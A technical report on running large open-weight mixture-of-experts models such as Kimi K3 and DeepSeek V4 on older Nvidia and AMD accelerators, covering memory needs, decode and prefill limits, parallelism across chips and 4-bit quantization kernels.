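# Running and fine-tuning open-weight frontier models on older AI chips

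## The models, the chips and the basic terms

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, whatever its licence terms. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax publish most of the largest ones, which remain somewhat behind the best closed models. Running such a model requires enough memory to hold the parameters, chips that can do the arithmetic, and software that connects the two. The chips don't have to be new. Universities, companies and hobbyists still own AI accelerators (chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks) that Nvidia and AMD sold years before today's models existed, and anyone can buy more of them second-hand. A rule requiring buyers to register new chips would not cover these older ones.

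### Parameters, tokens and experts

A language model is a very long sequence of multiplications and additions. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers the model multiplies by, and training adjusts them until the output is good. A release is mostly a file of these numbers. It also includes a small configuration file, which gives the number and dimensions of the model's layers, and a tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks). Developers usually don't release the training data, but running the model doesn't require it.

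To produce text, the software turns the input into tokens and passes them through the layers in order. The last layer produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one of the most likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next token. The model card in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 93 layers, a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens, and a limit of about a million tokens of text at once.

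The large open-weight models of 2026 share a design known as mixture of experts. In a dense network, every token passes through all the parameters. In a mixture of experts, most layers contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router in each of these layers scores the experts for each token and sends the token to only a few. Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* describes a compact example, MiniMax M2, which has 62 layers with 256 experts in each and sends every token to eight of them per layer. The model uses only 9.8 billion of its 229.9 billion total parameters, about 4%, to compute any one token, and these are called the active parameters. Kimi K3 uses 16 of 896 experts for each token, plus two shared experts that every token passes through, so 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters are active.

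Total parameters determine how much memory a model needs, and active parameters determine how much computation each token requires. The software cannot load only the experts it is about to use, because those are not determined until the router has run, and the next token will probably need others. A mixture of experts therefore needs as much memory as a dense model of the same total size but less arithmetic, which suits an owner of many slow chips better, provided the chips together have enough memory.

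DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026, is a partial exception. Besides its experts, it has two large lookup tables, which DeepSeek calls Engram memory. At each step, the model uses the last two, three or four tokens to look up only a handful of rows. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day‑0 Support for DeepSeek‑V4.1* describes moving these tables, which total 189 GiB, from the accelerators to the server's ordinary memory. In a test on four of Nvidia's recent GB300 chips, this made room for 36% more stored context and left the speed about the same. The total parameter count of a model like this therefore overstates the accelerator memory it needs.

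### Bits per parameter and the size of the file

The size of a model file is the number of parameters times the bits used for each. For years, models usually stored each parameter in 16 bits, in one of two floating-point formats, FP16 or BF16. At 16 bits, 2.8 trillion parameters fill 5.6 terabytes. Storing parameters in fewer bits is called quantization. FP8 halves the size and FP4 halves it again, while INT8 and INT4 store whole numbers in 8 and 4 bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so 4-bit formats add a scale factor that a small block of parameters shares. In MXFP4, the format of several recent releases, 32 parameters share one 8-bit scale, so each parameter takes 4.25 bits on average.

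In the past, users quantized finished 16-bit models themselves and lost some accuracy. Moonshot AI instead designed Kimi K3 to run with 4-bit weights. It included 4-bit quantization in training from the supervised fine-tuning stage onward, so the model's parameters adapted to the coarser format before release.

A published parameter count does not always cover everything in the file. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a deployment guide from the makers of a widely used program for running models, breaks the 511 GB download into its parts. Converted to gigabytes, they are:

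- experts, including those of a small draft module that guesses several tokens ahead: 557.2 billion parameters at 4 bits, 279 GB
- the two lookup tables: 196.6 billion parameters at 8 bits, 197 GB
- attention, routers and other dense parts: 7.4 billion parameters at 8 bits, about 7 GB
- the tables that turn tokens into numbers and back, with some small components: 2 billion parameters at 16 or 32 bits, about 4 GB
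- shared scale factors: 23.6 billion of them at 8 bits, 24 GB

DeepSeek's headline figure of 552 billion parameters for this model excludes the lookup tables, the draft module's 14 billion parameters and the scales. The file averages about 5.4 bits per parameter across all 763 billion parameters.

Anyone can also shrink a model further after its release. vLLM's *Kimi K3* lists a minimum of eight GB300s, or eight of AMD's MI350X or MI355X. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* cuts the experts to 2.5 bits, which fits the same model onto a single server with eight H200s, an earlier Nvidia chip, and leaves room for about 700,000 tokens of context. At 2.5 bits each, 2.8 trillion parameters take up 875 GB, and eight H200s have 1,128 GB of memory between them. Shrinking a model this much usually lowers its accuracy somewhat.

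### Open-weight models in late 2026

Most of the parameter counts below come from the models' developers: DeepSeek for the two V4 models, MiniMax for M4, and Moonshot AI for the Kimi K3 generation. The counts for Kimi K2.5 come from *Kimi-K2.5-MTP*, an adapted version uploaded by another company, Modular. K2.5 belongs to a line of one-trillion-parameter models that began in 2025 and is listed in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2*.

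| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Format of the weights | File size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | MXFP4 in Kimi K3, its base | about 1.5 TB (estimate) |
| MiniMax-M4 | 2.74 trillion | 66 billion | not yet released | not yet released |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | FP4 experts, mostly FP8 elsewhere | about 850 GB (estimate) |
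| Kimi K2.5 | 1.04 trillion | 32 billion | INT4 | about 550 GB (estimate) |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 552 billion, plus 197 billion in lookup tables | 8 billion in prefill, 16 billion in decode | MXFP4 experts, mostly MXFP8 elsewhere | 511 GB |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | FP4 experts, mostly FP8 elsewhere | about 150 GB (estimate) |

I estimated each model's size by multiplying its total parameters by 4.25 bits. The actual downloads should be somewhat larger, because parts of each model are stored at 8 or 16 bits per parameter.

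Kimi K3.1 Pro's entry is the least certain. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that the weights went up on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in early November. The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, is labelled "8-bit precision". The label may refer to the activations, the intermediate results that pass from layer to layer, since Kimi K3 combines 4-bit weights with 8-bit activations. If the weights themselves took 8 bits, the file would be about 2.8 TB.

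MiniMax announced M4 on 3 December 2026 and at first offered it only through its own services. *MiniMax M4 출시* (2026), a summary on the Korean PyTorch forum dated 4 December, reports that the public repository held a technical report and a notice that the weights would follow, but no licence. Two days later, DoNews' *MiniMax发布M4大模型* (2026), a machine-written news item, reported that the weights would be released after internal and external safety tests. Older chips might be able to run M4 once the weights are available.

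### Prefill and decode

Software runs a model in two phases. In prefill, it processes the input, and the chip can work on thousands of tokens in parallel because they are all available at the start. In decode, it generates the output one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. The software stores data about earlier tokens in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them at every step. The attention part of the model rereads this cache for each new token.

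The two phases strain different parts of a chip, as a rough calculation for DeepSeek V4-Flash on Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, makes plain. A token costs about two operations per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition, so 26 billion operations. The A100 can do at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second and would finish in 0.08 milliseconds. First, though, it has to fetch those 13 billion parameters from its memory. At 4.25 bits each they come to 6.9 GB, and at 2,039 GB per second the fetching takes 3.4 milliseconds, about 40 times as long as the arithmetic. With a single user, then, the arithmetic units stand idle for nearly all of decode, and memory bandwidth sets the speed. (One A100 is too small for the whole model. Spreading the model evenly over several chips shortens both times and leaves their ratio alone.)

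In prefill, by contrast, arithmetic limits the speed. An input of 30,000 tokens needs 780 trillion operations, or 2.5 seconds on an A100 at full speed. Those tokens together use almost every expert, but reading the entire 150 GB model once takes only 0.07 seconds, and a large group of tokens shares each read. Real times are longer in both phases because this calculation leaves out attention, traffic between chips, and the work of converting 4-bit numbers into a format the A100 can multiply.

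Serving many users at once makes decode more like prefill, because the chip can fetch a parameter once and use it for every user whose current token needs it. Mixture of experts weakens this effect because it sends different users' tokens to different experts. A server therefore needs a large batch of users before most of the parameters it fetches are used for more than one token.

Some developers now build the distinction into the model. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash has 40 layers. According to vLLM, prefill runs only the first 20, and the later layers take their long-range record of the input from the output of those 20. The table therefore gives this model two active counts.

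### The chips

Four properties of a chip matter here. Memory capacity determines how much of a model it can hold, memory bandwidth how fast it decodes for a few users, and arithmetic rate how fast it handles prefill, large batches and training. The fourth is native support, meaning which number formats its circuits can multiply directly. The table gives Nvidia's and AMD's published peak figures, rounded. It excludes the doubled arithmetic rates that Nvidia advertises for matrices in which half the entries are zero.

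| Chip | Launch | Memory | Bandwidth (GB/s) | 16-bit arithmetic (trillion operations/s) | Native floating-point formats of 16 bits or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia P40 | 2016 | 24 GB | 346 | 0.2 | FP16, but very slow |
| Nvidia V100 | 2017 | 16 or 32 GB | 900 | 125 | FP16 |
| AMD MI50 | 2018 | 16 or 32 GB | 1,024 | 27 | FP16 |
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 40 or 80 GB | 1,555 or 2,039 | 312 | FP16, BF16 |
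| Nvidia RTX 3090 | 2020 | 24 GB | 936 | 71 | FP16, BF16 |
| AMD MI210 | 2022 | 64 GB | 1,638 | 181 | FP16, BF16 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 80 GB | 3,350 | 989 | FP16, BF16, FP8 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2024 | 180–192 GB | 8,000 | 2,250 | FP16, BF16, FP8, FP4 |

Nvidia's P40 has almost no 16-bit floating-point capacity, so software normally computes on it in 32 bits, where it reaches 12 trillion operations per second. The RTX 3090 is a gaming card whose 16-bit rate doubles if it also adds up the products in 16 bits, though the results are less exact.

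Arithmetic speed has grown faster than memory bandwidth, and bandwidth faster than memory capacity. From the 80 GB A100 to the B200, the 16-bit arithmetic rate rose sevenfold, bandwidth fourfold and capacity a little over twofold. If the B200 computes in FP4, at roughly 9,000 trillion operations per second, it is nearly thirty times as fast as the A100 at arithmetic. A new chip's lead is therefore largest in prefill, training and serving many users at once. Its lead is much smaller when generating one answer for a single user, and smallest in the size of model it can hold. Older chips also differ more in arithmetic speed than in bandwidth. An MI50 has a twelfth of the A100's arithmetic rate but half its bandwidth, and slightly more bandwidth than an RTX 3090.

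### Two senses of "older"

In this report, "older accelerator" means a chip whose design includes no hardware for 8-bit or 4-bit floating-point arithmetic. Nvidia's Ampere generation, which includes the A100 and RTX 3090, falls in this group, as do Nvidia's earlier generations and AMD's MI50 and MI210. Nvidia's Hopper chips, the H100 and H200, have 8-bit hardware but not 4-bit, as do AMD's MI300X and MI325X. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and GB300, has both.

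A chip can run a model stored in a format its hardware doesn't support. On the MI300X and MI325X, for example, vLLM handles DeepSeek V4.1-Flash's 4-bit experts with a separate software routine. *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0*, a post from LMSYS, the group behind the serving program SGLang, describes a fast path for V4's experts that depends on Blackwell's 4-bit circuits, but it also reports V4-Flash running on H200s, which have no such circuits. For a single user, V4-Flash produced 266 tokens per second there with a short context and 240 with a context of 900,000 tokens. These results come from chips one generation behind the newest, so they are weaker evidence for what Ampere, which is two generations behind, can do.

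A chip of any generation can also be untracked, meaning it shipped before any rule required a record of its owner or location. A P40 from 2016 is untracked, and so is a B200 that left the factory the week before such a rule took effect. The two senses overlap in the second-hand market but describe different chips elsewhere, so confusing them leads to mistakes. A limit that holds for A100s may not hold for a warehouse of unregistered H100s. But an untracked fleet can do anything an A100 can, as long as it includes chips at least that good.

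The developer of an open-weight model pays for its training, and users can then get improvements by downloading new weights. In October 2026 DeepSeek replaced V4.1-Flash's weights without changing its architecture, and the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, rose from 31.2 to 42.3. Anyone who could run the September version could run the October one on the same machines. Kimi K3.1 Pro is likewise Kimi K3 with much more training and the same total and active size. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a rise from 55.95% to 61.2% on the company's internal test of long coding tasks.

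Model design can also make up for weak hardware. Huawei's 950DT has half the memory of a GB300 and 13% of its computing power, but MiniMax reports that M4 on the 950DT, at 100 tokens per second, delivered three times the throughput of Kimi K3.1 on the GB300. This is the company's own comparison, and it involves two different models. Above about 130 tokens per second for each user, M4's throughput falls below that of DeepSeek V4-Pro on the GB300, according to *MiniMax M4 출시*. The 950DT is itself a recent chip, so the result is more relevant to weak hardware than to old hardware. It still suggests that running a usable model depends less on having the newest chips.

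## How many older chips it takes to hold and run one copy

A replica is one loaded copy of a model together with the chips that hold it. Three divisions give the fewest chips a replica needs, its highest possible decode speed and its shortest possible prefill time. These are best cases. A large model spread over several servers can run at about a hundredth of the calculated speed, largely because of the links between the chips.

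### Memory capacity

The smallest number of chips that can hold a replica follows from

chips ≥ (weights + cache + overhead) / memory per chip

The weights are the model file, the cache is the KV cache of every request in progress, and the overhead is working space for the software. Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), a guide from a company that rents out AI chips, lists the Kimi K3 download as 1,560.94 GB. Holding the weights alone takes at least 20 A100s of 80 GB or 49 V100s of 32 GB. Data-centre chips usually come eight to a server, or node, so in practice an owner would use three A100 nodes or seven V100 nodes. The three A100 nodes have 1,920 GB in total, which leaves about 360 GB for cache and overhead. The seven V100 nodes would leave about 230 GB.

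A newer chip helps here only if it also has more memory. Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026), a guide from another cloud company, says that a server with eight 192 GB B200s has 1,536 GB of memory, 25 GB less than K3 needs.

### Why the documented H100 cluster has 32 chips

The H100 has 80 GB of memory, the same as the larger version of the A100, so the same division gives 20 chips. Users in a Hugging Face discussion arrived at 21 or 22. SGLang's documentation, however, specifies 32 H100s in four nodes, though it still lists that configuration as awaiting final verification.

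Hyperstack ran this configuration in July 2026, and its guide explains why it took 32 H100s. The software split every layer evenly across all the chips, so the number of chips had to divide both K3's 96 attention heads (parts of the attention layer that work side by side) and the 7,168 numbers that represent each token. Only 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 divide both. With 16 chips, each would have to hold 90.9 GiB of weights (a GiB is 7% more than a GB), but an H100 has only 79.2 GiB available.

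The loaded model also took up more memory than its file size. Splitting the file evenly over 32 chips would put 45.4 GiB on each, but Hyperstack measured 59.6 GiB. Spheron attributes the difference to components that every chip keeps in full and to buffers for converting the 4-bit weights. After loading, the software set aside about 7 GiB per chip for the KV cache and other attention data. The server's settings allowed requests of up to a million tokens, but the cache could hold only 140,352 tokens across all requests.

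Three A100 nodes would need a different split, because 7,168 is not divisible by their 24 chips. *Running Kimi K3 on 24 DGX Spark Systems*, a post on Nvidia's developer forum about a cluster of small desktop machines, considers a split that would suit the A100s. It divides the 93 layers into three groups of 31 and splits each layer within a group across eight chips. Each chip would then hold duplicate components for only a third of the layers, perhaps 5 GB instead of 15. Cache and other buffers would need about 9 GB more, as on the H100s, so K3 should just fit, since each A100 has 15 GB to spare.

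### Decode speed and bandwidth

To generate one token for one user, the chips have to read every active parameter once, along with that user's cache. This gives an upper limit:

tokens per second ≤ total memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

Generating one token with K3 requires reading roughly 130 GB of parameters. Its 104 billion active parameters would take up only 55 GB at 4.25 bits each, but K3 keeps some parameters in 16 bits. Its file is 73 GB larger than it would be if all 2.8 trillion parameters were stored at 4.25 bits. Each 16-bit parameter adds about 1.47 bytes, so there should be around 50 billion of them. According to Spheron, they include the attention layers and the routers, which every token uses. These 16-bit parameters therefore account for about 100 GB of the reading per token, and the other active parameters for 29 GB. The 130 GB estimate could be off by a fifth because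 Moonshot AI rounds the total parameter count to 2.8 trillion.

Twenty-four A100s can together read 49 TB per second from memory, so they can generate at most about 380 tokens per second. Reading takes 2.7 milliseconds per token, and the arithmetic takes only 0.03 milliseconds.

### Prefill and arithmetic

For prefill, the limit is a minimum time:

seconds ≥ 2 × active parameters × input tokens / usable arithmetic rate

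K3 takes about 6.2 quadrillion operations to process an input of 30,000 tokens. At their peak rate, 24 A100s would need 0.8 seconds for this and 56 V100s 0.9 seconds. Software that reaches half the peak rate takes twice as long, and attention adds more time as the input grows. Reading the entire model once would take the 24 A100s 0.03 seconds.

Prefill and decode strain different parts of a chip, so an owner of mixed chips can run them on separate machines. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) describes a deployment on two versions of the H20, a Hopper chip. The 141 GB version handled decode, which must keep the cache of every active request, and the 96 GB version handled prefill.

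### Batching and speculative decoding

Batching, or decoding for several users together, lets them share each reading of the attention layers and routers. FriendliAI's *DeepSeek V4 Flash W4A16 FP8* reports a test of DeepSeek V4-Flash on two RTX PRO 6000s, which are recent Nvidia workstation cards. Adding a second user raised total output from 47.5 to 84 tokens per second, while the time between one user's tokens rose only from 20.8 to 21.7 milliseconds.

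Experts are harder to share across a batch. If K3's routers picked experts evenly and at random, four tokens would make 64 choices in each layer and need about 62 different experts, so batching would save almost no expert reads. With 54 tokens, the 864 choices would fall on about 557 experts. The amount of data read per token would then drop from 130 GB to about 19 GB.

A user's deployment report on Hugging Face shows the effect of batching on K3, run on 16 H200s in two nodes. Going from one request at a time to 54 raised total output from 16.8 to 147 tokens per second, but the typical wait for a 512-token answer rose from 28 to 60 seconds. Doubleword's *Throughputmaxxing* reports a test on newer chips, with V4-Flash split four ways and 2,048 requests at once. Total output reached 5,856 tokens per second, or under three for each user, and by then the KV cache was full. Weights and cache share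 the same memory, so a replica that barely fits has little room for cache and can only serve small batches.

Speculative decoding produces several tokens for a single user from one reading of the weights. A small draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, as if they were a short input. The large model keeps the proposals that come before the first one it rejects, then adds a token of its own. The check uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle during decode, and older accelerators also have plenty of this spare capacity.

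K3's draft model, DSpark, proposes seven tokens at a time. Hyperstack quotes test results from vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), in which DSpark raised the speed for one user on eight GB300s from 111 to 331 tokens per second. The gain depends on how many proposed tokens the large model accepts, which varies with the text. SGLang didn't measure this for its published K3 speeds with speculation, but assumed 4.5 tokens per step. Large batches reduce the gain because they already use computing capacity that would otherwise be idle. In a mixture of experts, each proposed token may also need experts that the others don't, so more weights have to be read from memory.

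### Three ways to divide a model

How well a group of chips performs depends on how the software divides the model among them. The three main methods send very different amounts of data between chips.

Tensor parallelism gives every chip a slice of every layer. All the chips work on the same token, so a single user benefits from their combined bandwidth. But each chip produces only partial results, which the chips must add together in an operation called an all-reduce before they can continue. *A Switch-Centric In-Network Architecture for Accelerating LLM Inference in Shared-Memory Network* (2026) puts the usual number at two per layer, which makes 186 per token for K3. In decode for one user, each all-reduce combines only 14 KB of data, so its duration depends on the link's delay and hardly at all on its bandwidth. If each took a tenth of a millisecond, K3 could not exceed 54 tokens per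 second on any chip. In prefill for 30,000 tokens, each all-reduce combines 430 MB, which adds up to 80 GB over the whole model.

Pipeline parallelism gives each chip or group of chips a block of consecutive layers. Each group passes its result to the next, so three groups need only two transfers per token. But with only one user, the groups have to take turns. With K3 on three A100 nodes, eight chips would be reading at any moment while 16 sat idle, and the ceiling would fall from 380 to 125 tokens per second. With many users, the groups can all work at once on different requests.

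Expert parallelism places whole experts on different chips. The software sends each token's data to the chips that hold its chosen experts and collects the results. According to LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), this frees memory for larger caches and batches but creates heavy traffic between nodes and leaves some chips with more work than others. The imbalance is worst when serving a single user. One K3 token uses 16 routed experts per layer, so at least half the chips in a 32-chip cluster have no routed expert to read.

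### NVLink, PCIe and the network

Inside a server, Nvidia's NVLink can move 300 GB per second into an A100 and as much out of it. PCIe, the standard connection for expansion cards, manages about 32 GB per second each way on chips of that generation. A 100-gigabit network card between servers carries 12.5 GB per second. Through one such card per server, the all-reduces for a 30,000-token input would take K3 at least 6.4 seconds, eight times as long as the arithmetic on 24 A100s. Pipeline parallelism would send about 0.9 GB over the same network, which takes less than a tenth of a second. (K3's later layers also draw on the output of earlier ones, so the real amount is probably somewhat higher.)

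*SARATHI* (2023), a paper on scheduling prefill and decode, therefore recommends tensor parallelism only within a node that has fast links, and pipeline parallelism between nodes. Lambda, another cloud company, serves K3 this way on two nodes, with tensor parallelism across the eight chips in each. The exchanges take a lot of time even inside one server. The Switch-Centric paper reports that all-reduces among eight chips took up to 49% of prefill time and 19% of decode time, even though the links had hardware to speed up these operations.

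SGLang's documentation compares the methods for K3 prefill on 16 recent Nvidia chips, GB200s. With 32 requests in progress, a pipeline of 16 single chips processed 4,550 tokens per second per chip, while pure tensor parallelism processed 1,652. With fewer than about eight requests, the pipeline could not fill and processed only 1,227, while a combination of tensor and expert parallelism processed 1,947.

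### Calculated ceilings and measured speeds

The table compares three measurements of K3 with the bandwidth formula. All are for one user without speculative decoding.

| Chips | Connection | Total bandwidth (TB/s) | Ceiling (tokens/s) | Measured (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GB300 | NVLink | 64 | 490 | 111 |
| 16 H200 | NVLink within two nodes, fast network between them | 77 | 590 | 16.8 |
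| 32 H100 (PCIe version) | NVLink between pairs, PCIe within four nodes, Ethernet between them | 64 | 490 | 5.8 |

The GB300s were 19 times as fast as the H100s, even though their total bandwidth is the same, because the PCIe version of the H100 reads only about 2 TB per second, like an A100. Part of the difference comes from the 4-bit weights, which the H100 has to convert before it can multiply them. The user who tested the H200s blames this conversion for their low speed, but it can't explain why the H200s were three times as fast as the H100s with only 20% more bandwidth, since both used the same conversion routine. The connections between the chips are a more likely cause. At 5.8 tokens per second, each token took 172 milliseconds, and a delay of 0.9 milliseconds per all-reduce would account for all of that time.

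If software can run K3 on A100s at all, three nodes with NVLink between all eight chips in each might well be faster than Hyperstack's newer H100s, because all-reduces would stay inside each server and only two transfers per token would cross the network. Speculative decoding, which Hyperstack left off, should especially help a cluster with slow connections, since each round of 186 all-reduces would produce several tokens.

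Predicting real speeds requires modeling the links between chips as well as the chips themselves. *RAPID-LLM* (2025), a simulator that includes both, predicted published A100 timings for Llama models under tensor parallelism with an average error of 9.8%. Two earlier tools had errors of 24.7% and 38.9%.

### DeepSeek V4-Flash on four A100s

V4-Flash is small enough to run without a network between servers. A community version for A100s keeps the experts in 4 bits and converts everything else to 16 bits, which brings the file to 173 GB. Three 80 GB A100s could hold it, and four would leave about 147 GB for cache and overhead. Even if all 13 billion active parameters took 16 bits, generating a token would require reading 26 GB, so the ceiling for four A100s is at least 310 tokens per second. At their peak computing rate, they would process a 30,000-token input in 0.6 seconds.

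The version's developer tested it on eight A800s, a variant of the A100 with slower NVLink that Nvidia made for China. With speculative decoding, it generated about 217 tokens per second for one user and 1,232 for 16 users together, according to the model card. For one user, each pass through the large model yielded about four tokens, so the chips made about 54 passes per second. By the same cautious estimate of 26 GB per token, their memory bandwidth would allow over 600 passes per second, although checking several proposed tokens at once lowers that limit because it requires reading more experts. Small batches also leave the chips idle between many short operations, as LMSYS found when optimizing V4 on newer hardware. Since more chips don't shorten those waits, four A100s may not be much slower than eight for a single user.

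In LMSYS's launch-day test, four H200s generated 266 tokens per second, only about a fifth more than the A800s. The H200s made roughly twice as many passes per second, but the draft module available in April yielded only about 2.5 tokens per pass.

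## Running 4-bit and 8-bit models on chips built for 16-bit arithmetic

An A100 can run DeepSeek V4-Flash even though most of the model's parameters take 4 bits and the chip has no circuits for 4-bit floating-point numbers. The software leaves the 4-bit weights as they are in memory and converts them to 16 bits inside the chip just before multiplying. This saves memory and bandwidth, but the A100 lacks the faster low-precision arithmetic of newer chips, a disadvantage that matters mostly in prefill and large batches.

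### Number formats and their scales

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its rough size, and a fraction that places it between one power of two and the next. FP8 usually uses one bit for the sign, four for the exponent and three for the fraction. MXFP4 and NVFP4 use one, two and one, which leaves only the values 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and their negatives. INT4 has no exponent and covers the whole numbers from −8 to 7.

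The formats also differ in the scale factors that stretch or shrink the grid to fit the weights.

| Format | Shared scale | Average bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| FP8 | varies; DeepSeek-V3 has one per block of 128 × 128 weights | about 8 |
| MXFP4 | an 8-bit power of two for every 32 weights | 4.25 |
| NVFP4 | an FP8 number for every 16 weights, and a 32-bit number for the whole matrix | 4.5 |
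| INT4 | usually a 16-bit number for every 32 to 128 weights | 4.13 to 4.5 |

### Quantizing one block by hand

A common rule for whole-number formats, which Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *APEX4*, also use, sets the scale from the largest weight in the block:

scale = largest absolute value / (2^(bits − 1) − 1)

The INT4 scale is the largest absolute value in a block of weights divided by 7. For a block of eight weights whose largest absolute value is 0.63, the scale is 0.09, and dividing each weight by 0.09 and rounding gives the stored codes. MXFP4 allows only powers of two as scales, and its usual rule gives 0.125 for the same block.

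| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight | 0.42 | −0.11 | 0.07 | −0.63 | 0.25 | 0.02 | −0.34 | 0.18 |
| INT4 code | 5 | −1 | 1 | −7 | 3 | 0 | −4 | 2 |
| INT4 code × 0.09 | 0.45 | −0.09 | 0.09 | −0.63 | 0.27 | 0 | −0.36 | 0.18 |
| MXFP4 value | 3 | −1 | 0.5 | −6 | 2 | 0 | −3 | 1.5 |
| MXFP4 value × 0.125 | 0.375 | −0.125 | 0.063 | −0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.375 | 0.188 |

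INT4's error is at most 0.03 for any weight in the block. MXFP4 is more accurate on most of the small weights, but its error on the largest is 0.12 because its grid has no values between 4 and 6. NVFP4 uses the same grid with more finely spaced scales, so a scale near 0.105 would put the largest weight almost exactly on 6.

One extreme weight can ruin the accuracy of the other weights in its block. If the −0.63 were −6.3, the INT4 scale would be 0.9 and the other seven weights would round to zero. Smaller blocks reduce the number of weights affected but require storing more scales.

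### Multiplying 4-bit weights on a 16-bit chip

Weight-only execution means that the weights are small in memory while the activations, and the arithmetic itself, stay at 16 bits. The best-known software for it is Marlin, a set of kernels (programs that carry out one operation on the chip) written for Nvidia's Ampere generation. Frantar, Castro and colleagues (2024), in *MARLIN*, describe roughly these steps for INT4:

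1. Before the model starts, the software rearranges the packed weights so that each group of threads will find the ones it needs side by side.
2. The chip copies packed weights from its main memory into a small, fast memory next to the arithmetic units. A group of 32 threads fetches 1,024 weights with one instruction, and Ampere can do this copying in the background.
3. The kernel turns each 4-bit code into a 16-bit number. Ordinary conversion is slow, so Marlin places the four bits at the end of the bit pattern for 1,024. The file stores codes with 8 added, so the code 5 from the example above is a stored 13, which becomes 1,037. Subtracting 1,032 gives 5 again, now in FP16.
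4. The kernel multiplies by the block's scale, which gives 0.45.
5. The chip's 16-bit matrix circuits, which Nvidia calls Tensor Cores, multiply the result by the activations while the kernel unpacks the next weights.

The chip holds the 16-bit versions of the weights only briefly, in registers beside the arithmetic units. Because they are never stored in main memory or transferred to or from it, a 4-bit weight needs about a quarter of the memory capacity and bandwidth of a 16-bit one on any chip with a suitable kernel.

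This also makes the model faster if the chip processes few enough tokens each time it reads a weight. An 80 GB A100 can do about 76 operations in the time it takes to read one 4-bit weight. Each token needs two operations per weight, so up to about 38 tokens, the chip spends more time reading than computing, and 4-bit weights should be nearly four times as fast as 16-bit ones. The advantage then shrinks and disappears at about 153 tokens, where reading speed stops being the limit for 16-bit weights too.

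Measured speedups follow this pattern but fall somewhat short of the theoretical ones. On an A10, a smaller Ampere chip, Frantar and colleagues measured a speedup of about 3.9 times for large matrices with up to 16 to 32 tokens at once, falling to 1.5 times at 128. *LMDeploy Accelerates Mixed-Precision LLM Inference with TurboMind* (2025) reports less favourable results on the A100. TurboMind's INT4 kernel clearly beat 16-bit multiplication for batches of 1 to 16 but only matched it at 64, where Marlin was up to 20.3% slower than 16-bit. In theory, 4-bit weights should still have been more than twice as fast at that size. Unpacking the weights evidently takes time that the A100 can't fully overlap with other work.

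Whole models speed up less than single matrix multiplications, because attention and other operations still take the same time. In vLLM, Marlin made models up to 2.8 times as fast at a batch size of 16.

In a mixture-of-experts model, the bandwidth benefit of 4-bit weights depends on how many tokens each expert processes at once. V4-Flash sends each token to six of the 256 experts in a layer, so the average expert receives 38 tokens when about 1,600 users are served simultaneously. An older chip serving a few dozen users therefore gets nearly the full benefit.

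### The arithmetic that older chips miss

In prefill, thousands of tokens share each weight, so storing the weights in 4 bits hardly speeds up a chip that computes in 16. A chip with native support for lower-precision arithmetic can do the multiplication faster, provided the software shrinks the activations too. PyTorch's *Serving DeepSeek V4 on GB300 with SGLang* describes how SGLang at first multiplied V4's 4-bit expert weights by 8-bit activations, then added an option to use 4-bit activations with negligible loss of accuracy. On a B200, FP4 arithmetic has about four times the peak rate of 16-bit arithmetic.

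However, 16-bit arithmetic can slow a model much less than a comparison of peak rates suggests, because the peak rate does not always limit the model's speed. Evrard Nil, in a model card hosted by FriendliAI, expected 8-bit activations to make V4-Flash's prefill 1.5 to 2 times as fast on two H200s. But with the same INT4 expert weights, an input of about 24,000 tokens took about as long with 8-bit activations (1,658 milliseconds) as with 16-bit ones (1,691). Nil attributes this to the time spent reading the experts' weights and on attention work common to both versions. The attention work is the likelier cause. If the software handles the input in chunks of 8,192 tokens, each expert gets about 192 of them, well past the point where reading the weights should stop being the limit on an H200.

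### Whole-number arithmetic on Ampere

Ampere chips have fast circuits for 8-bit and 4-bit integers. An A100 can do 624 trillion INT8 operations per second, twice its 16-bit rate, and 1,248 trillion in INT4. To use these circuits, the software has to quantize the activations as well as the weights. Activations are harder to quantize because a few of them can be a hundred times larger than the average. A common remedy, SmoothQuant, divides the activations in the positions where these large values occur by a constant and multiplies the matching weights by it, which leaves the product unchanged.

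*Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death* (Kurtić, Marques and colleagues, 2025) compared both approaches on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. With one request at a time, a code-completion task took 81.9 seconds on 16 A100s at 16 bits, 50.1 seconds on eight with INT8 weights and activations, and 48.9 seconds on four with INT4 weights and 16-bit activations. When 16 A100s handled many requests at once, INT8 raised throughput by a factor of 2.53 and INT4 weights by 2.21. INT8 arithmetic is therefore the better choice for a busy server, and INT4 weights are better when chips are scarce.

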